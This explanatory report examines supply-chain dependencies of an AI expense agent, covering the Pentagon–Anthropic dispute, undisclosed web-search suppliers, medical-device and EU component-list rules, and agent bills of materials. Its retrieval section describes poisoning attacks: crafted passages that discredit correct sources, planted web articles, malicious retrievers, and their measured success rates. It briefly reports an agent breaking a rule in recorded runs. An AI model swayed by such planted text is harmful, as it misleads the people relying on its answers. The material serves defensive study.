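American models can also quickly become unacceptable to a buyer. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using it for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The dispute was about contract terms, and nobody had found malicious code in Claude. But contractors still had to find out where they were using it, the same task that followed the LiteLLM attack.

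A Pentagon memo of 6 March set a deadline of 2 September, 180 days later, for removing Anthropic's products. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a nearly identical memo, dated 2 April, that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. By July, contractors were receiving requests to identify and remove Anthropic products and to certify that they did not use them. The law firm Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) calls the demands a patchwork because agencies, and even offices within one agency, sent different certifications.

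How much a contractor has to check depends on the scope of such a certification. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that one of the two laws involved could restrict Claude only in Pentagon contracts, not in a contractor's work for other customers. On that reading, a contractor had to know which projects used Claude, whereas a promise not to use Claude at all would require it to check every department.

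Either way, a list of the contractor's own Anthropic accounts would not be enough. Its programmers might select Claude in another company's editor, a customer-service product might route difficult questions to Claude, or a supplier's agent might use it as a subagent. The contractor would have to ask each supplier, and those suppliers would have to ask theirs. Without a current dependency graph that included models, the contractor could unknowingly sign a false statement. A search of such a graph would find most of these uses.

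The legal position is unsettled. Hegseth's determination relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims, finding that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

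The D.C. Circuit judges disagreed about what counts as a supply-chain risk under a law that refers to actions that "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that opposes the ruling, the majority held that the supplier needs no bad motive. The dissenting judge thought Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. If the majority's reading stands, a supplier's openly stated conditions of use can make its model legally a supply-chain risk, and contractors may have to trace models for reasons that no security scan would reveal.

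Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

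## Undisclosed sources in web search and retrieval

An agent also depends on the text it looks up. So far the expense agent can search only the company's policy documents. If the company adds web search so that the agent can check whether the tourist tax on a hotel bill from a small town is genuine, an employee's reimbursement can depend on a web page that nobody at the company has seen.

### From a question to a passage

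The main model first decides whether to search. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of AI answers about mental health, found that GPT-5.4 mini searched the web for only 50.3% of its requests, although search was available for all of them. If the expense agent doesn't search, it takes the tax rate from its training data.

If the agent searches, it writes a query and sends it to a search supplier. The supplier searches its index, a store of pages that its crawler copied earlier, and ranks the matches. The agent's software then puts passages from the top results into the model's input. The policy index works in much the same way, but the company controls more of the chain.

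| Link | The company's policy index | Rented web search |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Varies with each request | Varies with each request |
| Supplier | The company itself | Known, though its own suppliers may not be |
| Index | Can be listed, with a date and a hash | Changes all the time |
| Ranking | Can be listed: an embedding model and its settings | Up to the supplier, which can change it without notice |
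| Passages | Vary, but come from listed documents | Vary, and may come from any page in the index |

In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked the web version of ChatGPT 80 questions 20 times each to measure how much it varies. With GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT never used the user's own words as its search query, and in about 70% of runs with a question in Chinese, it searched only in English. Of the pages it found for a question, 44.5% turned up in just one of the 20 runs and 7.7% in at least 14. Two runs that each found 20 pages would typically have about nine in common.

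A model that searches more widely reads even more pages that nobody could have listed. GPT-5.4 Thinking, tested on fewer questions, averaged nearly 12 queries and 74 pages per answer. A company can name its search supplier before deployment but not the pages its agent will read. Passing a test once is also weak evidence that the agent will pass again, because it may read different pages the next time.

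### ChatGPT and Grokipedia

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, had cited Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. A language model writes Grokipedia's articles. Stan Ventures' *ChatGPT Is Citing Musk’s Grokipedia in Some Responses* reports that the Guardian counted nine citations over more than a dozen questions. According to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*, some appeared in answers about the Iranian government's ties to a telecommunications company and about the historian Richard Evans, who was an expert witness in a libel trial over Holocaust denial.

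According to The Free Press Journal's *Is Wikipedia's End Near?*, ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia on some better-known controversies, such as the January 6 insurrection and the HIV/AIDS epidemic. It may have used Grokipedia for questions on which it found few other sources, such as the tourist tax of a small town.

A dozen or so questions picked by journalists can't show how often this happens. The marketing-data company Ahrefs had a much larger sample of 13.6 million prompts. Storyboard18 reports that Grokipedia appeared in more than 263,000 of ChatGPT's responses to them, or about 2%, while English Wikipedia had around 2.9 million citations. The prompts may not match what people ask. In March, *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026) counted about 356,000 Grokipedia citations across several AI products, against 24.9 million for Wikipedia. Wikipedia's lead is much larger there because the count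 includes Google's products, which cite Wikipedia heavily.

OpenAI told the Guardian that its search draws on a "broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints" and that it filters out links associated with severe harms. This policy is reasonable for a general search product, but a company could not use it to work out which sites its agent might rely on. The mix of sources also changes over time. *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports that government health, research and regulatory sites had climbed among ChatGPT's most-cited US sources by October. ChatGPT's users did nothing to cause this shift, which was probably an improvement.

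ChatGPT displayed the citations, so the journalists could see where the answers came from. A person can click on a link and decide whether to trust the source. The expense agent would use the page to approve or reject a claim, perhaps without anyone checking the link. The agent would also depend on xAI's model, which wrote the page, even if the company had never bought anything from xAI.

A site's content can also change substantially while its address stays the same. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found signs of a mass rewrite on 14 March and no changes to articles after 24 April. On 34,519 pages with suggested edits, they found no decision on any edit in the previous three months. None of the roughly 480 pages with archived copies from before and after 24 April had new text. A company that reviewed and approved Grokipedia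 in February would by June have been relying on rewritten articles that nobody was correcting.

### Google results bought through SerpApi

A citation in an AI agent's answer shows which web page it used, but not which company's search found the page. In August 2025, The Information's *OpenAI Is Challenging Google—While Using Its Search Data* reported that OpenAI had been using Google's search results to help answer ChatGPT questions. OpenAI got the results from SerpApi, a company that scrapes Google's result pages and sells the data. The report cites two people with knowledge of the arrangement.

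SerpApi listed OpenAI as a customer on its website as recently as May 2024 and later removed the reference, according to a passage quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Using SerpApi To Scrape Google Search Results* (2025). OpenAI was therefore probably a customer. It is much less clear how many ChatGPT answers depended on SerpApi, because the report mentions only current events such as news and sport, and OpenAI may have changed suppliers since.

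This was a withheld dependency, like the base model of Composer 2. A user who checked every link in an answer would still not have found SerpApi, because the links lead to the news sites. Outsiders can occasionally expose such a supplier with a trap. Search Engine Land reports that Reddit, in a lawsuit against SerpApi, the AI search company Perplexity and others, alleges that it published a post only Google's crawler could see and that the post later appeared in Perplexity's results. Few companies could run such a test on their own suppliers.

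An undisclosed supplier matters partly because it can disappear. Google sued SerpApi on 19 December 2025, asking the court to stop its scraping (DeLaine Prado, 2025, *Why we’re taking legal action against SerpApi’s unlawful scraping*). A judge dismissed the case in July 2026, holding that search results are public facts (Stan, 2026, *Court tosses Google's DMCA suit against scraper SerpApi*). Google lost again in November but got 21 days to amend its complaint (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*). If Google had won, agents that relied on SerpApi without their operators' knowledge could have suddenly started giving older or different answers.

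Suppliers also withdraw products for ordinary business reasons. Microsoft retired its Bing Search APIs on 11 August 2025, according to Sacra's *OpenAI competition threatens SerpApi*. Developers who had listed Bing as a dependency at least knew which of their products needed a replacement for it.

### False passages in a document collection

Someone who can add a document to the index an agent searches may be able to choose the agent's answers. The document can contain instructions to the model, as a poisoned tool description does, but a false statement may be enough. Research on such attacks goes back to *PoisonedRAG* (2024). RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to a model along with the question.

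In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested a recent version of the attack on a collection of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, with 921 questions and one planted passage per question. Each planted passage began with the question so that the search would rank it highly. It then attributed the correct answer to many outdated sources and presented a false answer as confirmed by the latest data. The search found the planted passage almost every time.

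Korn used the same model, GPT-5 mini, in several systems. The plain system searched once and gave the model the top ten passages. The agentic one let the model search repeatedly and open individual documents. The recursive one let the model write code to search through about 2,600 passages. Korn also tested an ordinary false passage that used no tricks to improve its ranking or discredit other sources. The success rates below cover only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack and for which the model received the false passage.

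| System | Correct answers without an attack | Success of the crafted passage | Success of the ordinary wrong passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.0% | 81.9% | 49.3% |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 43.8% | 14.9% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 24.4% | 16.1% |

The last column matters even to a company that no one is attacking, because an outdated document, such as last year's hotel limits, also counts as an ordinary wrong passage.

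The experiment favoured the attacker in that each passage targeted a question known in advance. But Korn kept only questions for which the search also found a correct passage, which helped the defence. The recursive system's advantage may come partly from the number of genuine passages it read. The results also cover only one small model. *DenialRAG* (2026) compared five attacks on eight models from four vendors and found that success depended strongly on the model, so the company would have to test its own model.

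Unlike many earlier experiments, commercial systems also split documents into chunks before indexing them. This can cut a planted text in half and make the attack much weaker. However, *Confundo* (2026) presents an attack designed to survive the splitting, and warns that a company testing itself with the older attacks could overestimate its security.

An attacker may be able to manipulate retrieval without changing the documents. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) studied malicious retrievers, the models that select passages for an agent. Such a retriever can hide relevant evidence, keep returning one chosen document, or make the agent search longer than necessary. The expense agent's retriever is its embedding model, which the company left off its diagram. The model belongs in the component list, with a hash if the company runs it.

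### False pages on the open web

On the web, an attacker can publish a page and wait for the crawler to add it to a supplier's index, which the attacker can't write to directly. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this with 27 articles, using ordinary accounts on nine publishing platforms. One set described a concept the researchers had made up. Within seven days, eight of ten AI search products had cited it.

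After ChatGPT first cited the invented concept, it did so again in 7 of the next 20 responses, and 2 of the 20 repeated a detail that the researchers had planted. Grok cited the articles in 30 of 32 responses. The articles had far less effect on a widely discussed opinion topic, where only three products cited them. As with Grokipedia, the risk seems greatest where little else has been written. Planting such material is also cheap. The team paid a marketing firm $14 for 13 posts about another invented topic, and one AI search product cited them within an hour.

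A false page can do harm even when many correct ones are available. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built an artificial web of 15,476 articles and placed one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. It made hardly any more searches and page visits than without the false article (6.61 per question instead of 6.45), so it rarely looked for confirmation. A small group of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. All six models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may check more carefully.

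### What a company can declare about web search

The *supplier* is the easiest part to declare. The company can name the supplier in the component list and require it by contract to disclose whose index it searches and to give notice before changing that index. The record should also include whether search is on and how the agent reaches it. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that turning on search lowered accuracy in every condition tested. On one safety benchmark, accuracy fell by 7.9 percentage points through the API and 1.5 in ChatGPT. Tests the company ran without search, or in ChatGPT instead of through the API, may therefore not apply to its agent.

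If the search tool allows it, the company can also declare a list of *permitted domains*. For tourist taxes, it could permit only official government sites, which would exclude Grokipedia and the planted articles. The agent would find nothing for a town that publishes its rate elsewhere, and would have to pass the claim to a person. A long list of popular sites would protect much less. Liu, Hong and colleagues found that ordinary users could publish on an average of 12.7 of the 20 domains that each product cited most.

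An *index date* for the policy documents lets the finance director see whether the index includes this year's hotel limits. A web index has no single date, because the crawler copies pages at different times. In the experiment with planted articles, the wait for a first citation ranged from 24 hours to more than five days, so even an accurate date would soon be outdated. The company can record the time of each search instead.

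The company can record the pages themselves only as the agent uses them, in a *log of retrieved passages*. OpenAI's API partly does this by listing both the pages a search returned and the pages the answer cited. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 averaged 25.7 returned pages and 5.4 cited pages per response. A log of citations alone would therefore omit roughly four-fifths of the returned pages, any of which might have influenced the answer.

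Web addresses are not enough either, because a page can change after the agent reads it, as Grokipedia's did in March. The log should include the text that the model received. If the search tool returns only addresses, the company can download the pages itself, but it may get a different version from the one the model read. A better method is for the company to run the search in its own software, pass the passages to the model and save them. Each entry should also include the query, the time and the model's name. The name is needed because two sessions switched to a different model without notice during the tests of ChatGPT.

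If a page about tourist taxes turned out to be false, the company could search such a log for every claim that involved the page, much as it would search for uses of a malicious package. The log would show that the model had received the passage, but not whether the passage determined the answer. It would also come too late to stop a payment. For larger claims, the company could have the agent wait for a person to open the page whenever it relies on an unfamiliar site.

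## Medical devices and other rules that require a component list

The company with the expense agent can probably choose whether to keep a component list, but makers of many US medical devices must have one. Since March 2023, anyone applying to sell a new device that could connect to the internet has had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an SBOM. Other industries have their own rules. Friedman and Leiserson (2026) report in *Driving AI Transparency* that in June 2026 a commercial tracker listed 88 standards and regulations related to SBOMs.

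### Which devices need an SBOM

Congress added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect 90 days later. The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines a "cyber device" as a device that includes software the applicant has validated, installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and has technological features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats.

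The FDA's February 2026 guidance interprets the second condition broadly. A drug-infusion pump with a USB port for service engineers counts as able to connect because somebody could connect it, even if the manufacturer never intended that. A device with Bluetooth or a serial port also counts.

The duty arises when a manufacturer applies to sell a device. It covers the main routes to market, including 510(k), in which the manufacturer argues that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A pump that the FDA cleared in 2019 needs no SBOM unless the manufacturer changes it enough to require a new application. Hospitals keep equipment for many years, so they will own devices without a filed SBOM for a long time.

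### What the manufacturer files

The law requires an SBOM that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software. The manufacturer must also submit a plan for finding and fixing flaws after the device goes on sale, and must make updates available.

The law doesn't specify how deep the SBOM should go, but the FDA's guidance recommends including the manufacturer's own components, those from third parties, and the upstream dependencies of both. If a pump used the expense agent's PDF library to produce reports, its SBOM should include the image decompressor too. For each component, the manufacturer should state whether anyone still maintains it and when support ends. It should also list all known vulnerabilities and assess the risk from each.

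The support date is a useful addition because it would warn a buyer about abandoned software. The FDA also wants a plan for replacing a third-party component if support for it ends. The expense agent's owner needs a similar plan for the main model, which its provider may withdraw.

However, the guidance is not binding. The law requires manufacturers to give the SBOM only to the FDA, although hospitals have to find their affected pumps when someone reports a flaw. The FDA recommends that manufacturers make current SBOMs available to users at all times. It also recommends updating the SBOM when the software in marketed devices changes, whereas section 524B requires a new one only with a new application.

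It is also unclear how well the law would fit a device containing an AI agent. The statute refers to "software components", a term that clearly covers a package but less obviously covers a rented model that the device reaches over the internet, or a text file of instructions like SKILL.md.

### What the FDA does with the SBOM

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that since a transitional policy expired on 1 October 2023, the agency has placed early holds on electronic 510(k) applications whose cybersecurity sections lack accurate answers or the relevant attachments.

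If a manufacturer submits the documents but the evidence in them is inadequate, the FDA can refuse to find the device substantially equivalent to an existing one. One example in its guidance is nursing station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat. A manufacturer that can't supply the SBOM information should explain why, though the SBOM remains a legal requirement for a cyber device.

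Checking that an SBOM exists is easier than checking that it is correct. The FDA's *CDRH Software Bill of Materials Completeness and Vulnerability Scanner* (2025) describes a program that was still in development in mid-2025, more than two years after the law took effect. A reviewer uploads an SBOM, and the program checks whether the expected fields are filled in and compares the components with lists of known vulnerabilities.

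Such a program could detect that the PDF library has no version number. But if the manufacturer left out the image decompressor, every remaining entry could still be complete. To find the omission, the FDA would need to compare the SBOM with the device's software.

### Whether mandatory SBOMs work

Counts of SBOMs filed or applications put on hold measure compliance, not patient safety. CISA's guidance says that organisations with SBOMs respond to new vulnerabilities significantly faster than those without, but it cites no measurement. This is plausible because searching a list is faster than examining every device, but the time a hospital saves depends on whether its lists are accurate and whether anyone searches them.

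The FDA recommends that manufacturers track three measures that would help to settle the question:

- the percentage of identified vulnerabilities that they fix
- the time from identifying a vulnerability to fixing it
- the time from releasing a fix to installing it in devices in use, as far as they know it

Manufacturers should include these in new applications and in the annual reports that some devices require. Researchers could then compare devices approved before and after March 2023. Even if the newer devices did better, the SBOM might not be the reason, because the same law also required manufacturers to plan for vulnerabilities and provide updates. A fairer test would compare hospitals that had received SBOMs with hospitals that hadn't, for the same devices and the same flaw.

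There is better evidence about the accuracy of SBOMs. Yu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Correctness of Metadata-based SBOM Generation*, ran four popular SBOM generators on 7,876 open-source projects. The generators produced inconsistent lists for the same projects, and all four omitted dependencies. Such tools therefore miss dependencies in ordinary software as well as in skills, where they miss most of them. The researchers also showed that an attacker could hide a malicious package by exploiting differences in how the generators read package files.

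CISA wants readers to be able to infer that a flaw in an unlisted package doesn't affect the product, but omissions weaken that inference. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 devices and 50 of them contain a flawed component. If each affected device's SBOM has a 90% chance of listing that component, a search will find about 45 and miss 5. About 0.5% of the roughly 955 remaining devices are affected, compared with 5% of all devices before the search. The search is worth doing, but the hospital would be wrong to conclude that every remaining device is safe.

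The latest official guidance does little to test for omissions. CISA's 2026 document added ten fields, including the stage of development at which the author made the SBOM and the author's signature, which can be valid even if the list is incomplete. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* identifies the gap in its headline. CISA treats the accuracy and completeness of an SBOM as outside the document's scope, though it suggests using tools that analyse finished programs to look for unlisted components.

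### Three European designs

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* covers most hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network. It requires manufacturers to draw up a machine-readable SBOM covering "at the very least the top-level dependencies". If a vendor sold the expense agent as a product, its SBOM would have to name the PDF library but could omit the image decompressor.

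The SBOM belongs in the manufacturer's technical documentation, which market surveillance authorities can request. Buyers see it only if the manufacturer chooses to share it. The manufacturer must keep the documentation up to date for at least as long as it supports the product. Under the act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from 11 December 2027. They would not apply to the company's own expense agent, because the company built it for internal use and doesn't sell it.

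The *Digital Operational Resilience Act* (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU to keep a register of all their contracts for information technology services. They must report new contracts to their supervisors at least once a year and provide the full register on request. If a service supports a critical or important function, the register must also include the subcontractors that the service effectively depends on.

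This register is based on contracts, so it and an SBOM would each include some dependencies that the other misses. If a bank ran the expense agent, the register would include the currency firm and the provider of the main model. It would omit the free email server, which the bank downloaded without a contract, and LiteLLM, which many companies installed the same way. The firm that sells the exchange-rate feed could appear only if the bank considered expense claims a critical or important function, which is unlikely.

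The third design is the EU's *AI Act*, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The documentation must explain how the software components build on or feed into one another, how the developer used any third-party tools or pretrained systems, and how the system interacts with outside software, including other AI systems. This documentation comes closer to describing an agent than an SBOM does, but it can be written as prose. Friedman and Leiserson point out that the act does not specifically require an AI bill of materials.

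Authorities can ask for the documentation, and the developer has to keep it up to date. A company that buys the system receives instructions for use but has no general right to the full documentation. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The expense agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the postponement makes little difference to it.

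| Rule | Who sees the record | How deep it goes | When it must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | The FDA; users too, if manufacturers follow its advice | Not set by law; the FDA asks for upstream dependencies | With each new application; the FDA advises regular updates |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Authorities on request; buyers if the manufacturer agrees | At least top-level dependencies | Throughout the support period |
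| DORA | Financial supervisors | Direct suppliers, plus key subcontractors for critical functions | Continuously, with a report at least yearly |
| AI Act | Authorities on request | Main components and third-party tools, with no fixed depth | Before sale and whenever it goes out of date |

None of these rules guarantees that the people who run a system receive a complete and current list. The FDA's recommendations come closest, because they cover both upstream dependencies and continuous access for users.

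### The US attestation rule and its withdrawal

The US government has also abandoned a supply-chain requirement. From 2022, a White House policy called for companies selling software to federal agencies to attest that they followed certain secure development practices. The law firm Wiley's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate* reports that CISA completed a common form for these attestations in 2024 and that agencies were using it.

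On 23 January 2026 the director of the White House budget office withdrew the policy. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called the old rules "unproven and burdensome" and said they put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from setting requirements suited to their own needs, and neglected insecure hardware.

Vought's memo gives no figures for the burden and cites no study of the effect. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner, who heads the industry group SAFECode, disputed the main complaint, saying the group had not found the attestation especially burdensome. Its main concern was that the form covered only some of the practices in the underlying federal standard. He argued that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet that standard already. This may not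 be true of smaller suppliers, for whom the paperwork could be a larger share of the work.

A former Biden administration official called the withdrawal the Trump administration's "first major policy step back" on cybersecurity, according to CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds ‘burdensome’ Biden-era secure software memo*. Agencies must still maintain a complete inventory of their software and hardware. They may also keep using the attestation form and write contracts that require suppliers to provide a current SBOM on request.

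The episode is weak evidence against component lists, because the withdrawn rule concerned attestations, which are suppliers' statements about how they develop software. The maker of the expense agent's email server could truthfully attest to careful development, and a customer would still not know whether the server contained LiteLLM. An SBOM lists the product's components, so somebody can check the list against the product.

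Vought's objection to compliance for its own sake does apply to SBOMs, though, because a supplier can produce a poor list automatically and an agency can file it unread. His memo would let each agency decide when a list is worth requesting, which avoids some useless paperwork but could leave suppliers facing different demands from each customer.

The memo recommends that such contracts require an SBOM of the "runtime production environment" for cloud platforms. This would suit the currency server, though the company would have to request a new list after each change.

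CISA says cloud software changes so often that sending a new SBOM with every change could overwhelm both the supplier and the customer. It suggests that customers could instead fetch snapshots automatically through an API.

### Official guidance for AI systems

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published voluntary guidelines that contain 50 elements in seven groups. The guidelines supplement an ordinary SBOM. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following them could help companies meet some of their obligations under the AI Act.

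The guidelines are strongest on models. Under them, a model's record should give its producer, version, hash, licence and training methods, and a description that can include the earlier model it was built from. A record that included the earlier model would have named Kimi K2.5 as the base of Composer 2. Whoever writes the record should mark the hash as unknown if they have no access to the model's files, as with a rented model.

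The guidelines are vaguer about what an agent can use. They list *tools* as an example of supporting software, and outside APIs, web searches and agent communication protocols as examples of data flows. They mention AI agents as possible parts of a larger system, but do not name *skills* or *subagents*, and they have no element for the text of a tool's description.

The working group considered adding a system's level of autonomy, which would help people judge how much damage a compromise could do. It left this out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy differently, including through safety rules. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, expects the guidelines to be revised as the technology develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

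Friedman and Leiserson criticise the guidelines in their June 2026 paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Friedman led much of the US government's earlier work on SBOMs, so he is well informed but also has a stake in the approach. They argue that elements nobody has to supply can't serve as a minimum. They also find some elements, such as "security controls", too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently, and say the working group didn't involve enough of the people who would use them.

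They propose a shorter list of facts about models and datasets, including each one's source and the earlier models or datasets it derives from. They expect developers of the most widely used models to withhold some of these facts as trade secrets. In that case, the record should state that the information is missing, so that a buyer at least knows about the gap.

Their draft contract clause is broader than their list. It would require a supplier to keep an inventory of "all components", including software, models, datasets, retrieval resources, tools and services. Applied to the expense agent, the clause and the G7 guidelines would cover the following:

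| Part of the expense agent | G7 guidelines | Draft contract clause |
|---|---|---|
| PDF library and image decompressor | Covered as software | Covered as software |
| Receipt-reading model | Covered, with its base model as an example of what to describe | Covered as a model |
| Index of policy documents | Databases given as an example | Covered as a retrieval resource |
| Email and currency servers | Tools and outside APIs given as examples | Covered as tools and services |
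| Text of the tool descriptions | Not named | Not named |
| Hotel-bill skill | Not named | Not named, though "all components" could include it |
| Subagent's place in the workflow | Agents mentioned, but no element for the hand-over | Not named |

The clause would leave the inventory with the supplier, who would use it to assess newly reported risks. Friedman and Leiserson base this idea on existing rules such as the payment card industry's security standard, which requires an inventory of custom software and the third-party components in it. A supplier could start keeping an inventory now, before anybody agrees on a standard format. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that customers would have to trust a list they couldn't see.

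They therefore want governments to phase in a requirement that customers receive a component list. Their draft legislation would give an official 540 days to settle the minimum contents and another 180 days to start changing the procurement rules. Agents' components could change considerably in those nearly two years. But if governments required a list before agreeing on its contents, every customer could ask for something different. Once a contract includes a list, omitting a component could be a breach, which would give suppliers a reason to be accurate.

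Friedman and Leiserson do not claim that such a list would capture how an agent behaves at run time, and they think methods for managing run-time risks are too immature to impose on every AI system. Even their stricter proposal would therefore leave it to the company to record which tool descriptions, skill files and passages the expense agent's main model received while handling a claim.

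## Arguments for and against making a dependency graph a condition of deployment

None of these rules requires a company to have a complete dependency graph before it deploys an agent. Whether a rule should require one depends on what the finance director needs to know to approve the expense agent. She is vouching for one system in one use, which engineers call deployment assurance. In fields such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers set out the reasoning in a document called a *safety case*.

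### What a safety case has to show

A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment, according to a definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and describes safety cases in terms of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement, and an argument explains why the evidence, such as a test result, supports it.

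Suppose the finance director says that the expense agent pays the wrong amount on fewer than 2% of claims under €500, and her evidence is one error in 300 test claims. To show that the evidence supports her statement, she has to argue that the test claims resemble real ones, that somebody marked the results correctly, and that the agent now paying claims is the same in relevant respects as the one her staff tested. Dependencies matter most to the last point. If the currency firm rewrites its tool's description after the test, the results are still accurate for the agent her staff tested, but the company is no longer running that agent.

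Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, defines a deployment as a model with its settings, a prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and an environment that includes the users. Changing any of these may change what the agent does, so results for one deployment don't carry over to another without a further argument, even if the change is an improvement. In 456 recorded runs of a phone company's customer-service agent, the agent broke a rule against restoring lines with expired contracts in 30 of the 32 runs where the rule applied. A program that blocks the agent from restoring these lines would prevent this, but adding it creates a new deployment, so Huang does not count the old agent's good results on other rules as evidence about the new one.

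Lee and colleagues point out that aircraft software stays frozen after certification, whereas an AI application often relies on a model that another company can update without notice. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that an agent may change too fast for people to maintain its safety case by hand. It recommends tracking changed assumptions, remaining unknowns and events that invalidate the argument. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, proposes that the safety case's main claim should identify the system and model versions, the tools and the system's authority. The safety case should also state which changes require new tests.

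A dependency graph can support a safety case but can't replace one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) stresses that a safety case must address whether the system is safe enough, not whether its design follows a standard. Even if a company had a complete and accurate list of the expense agent's components, the agent could still pay every claim twice.

### The argument for a requirement

Anyone who approves an agent based on tests is claiming that the tests apply to the agent in use. They have no good reason to claim this if they don't know what the agent consists of. On this view, a mandatory dependency graph is only what an honest approver needs anyway.

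An argument for compulsion, whether by law or by a customer, starts from Chu's point that operators pay for safeguards, while much of the harm from leaving them out falls on users and others who had no part in the decision. Economists call this a negative externality, and it often justifies regulation. The argument applies only partly to the expense agent. The company loses its own money when the agent overpays, so it already has a reason to prevent this. It has less reason to protect its employees' bank details, and a vendor selling the agent to other companies would have even less.

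Friedman and Leiserson also expect component lists to make markets work better, because buyers who can see where components come from can reward suppliers for better components. One small customer probably can't make the currency firm reveal who supplies its exchange rates, but a rule that applies to all the firm's customers might.

The weak point of the argument is the phrase "in relevant respects". The finance director needs to know about the components that matter, which may be far fewer than all of them, but it is hard to tell in advance which those are. LiteLLM was unrelated to what McMahon was doing when it ran on his laptop, yet it could read his passwords. This suggests listing everything that runs with access to passwords, money or private data, even if it seems unimportant to the agent's task.

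Frequent testing could replace part of the graph. If the company reran its 300 test claims every night, it would notice many changes without knowing which component had caused them. But such tests would not have revealed that postmark-mcp was sending copies of emails to an attacker, because the emails still arrived as usual.

### What an agent BOM would contain

Chu proposes an agent BOM with fields for models, prompts, tools and packages, some required and some optional. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) focuses on what the agent has permission to do and refers to a separate SBOM for packages.

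| Part of the agent | Chu | Dutta and Moharir |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name and version required; hash or certificate optional | Provider, version and where it runs |
| Standing instructions | Hash and origin required | Hash and controls on changes |
| Tools | Name and version required; signature and date of last review optional | Source, description, permissions, side effects and risk tier |
| Memory and data | Hash of the starting memory, optional | Sources, sensitivity and how long the agent keeps them |
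| Freedom to act | Permissions of each tool | Autonomy level, approval steps, credentials and emergency stop |
| Packages | Name and version required | Link to an SBOM |

Neither has a category for skills, so the company would have to list the hotel-bill skill under another category. Wang and colleagues want an agent BOM to include skills and show relationships, such as which agents can call which tools and which checks protect high-impact actions.

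For a *closed model*, whose weights the company can't hash, Chu would use a certificate from the provider that ties the model's name to a versioned API address. This would work like the certificates that tie a website's name to its encryption key. The company could check the certificate without seeing the weights but would have to trust the provider, as Chu acknowledges.

Dutta and Moharir filled in their format for 13 open-source agents and report that it covers 14 of 16 capabilities, compared with 1 for an ordinary SBOM. This is weak evidence that the format is better, because they chose the 16 capabilities themselves and SBOMs were never meant to describe an agent's authority. The format is more useful for deciding what to review first. Seven of the 13 agents combined a high level of autonomy with powerful tools.

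### A record of what one run used

An agent bill of materials (BOM) made before deployment shows what an expense agent could use, but not what it used to process a particular hotel bill. *Harnessing Agent Skills* proposes a record of a single run, called a *Runtime Skill Bill of Materials*, or Skill-BOM.

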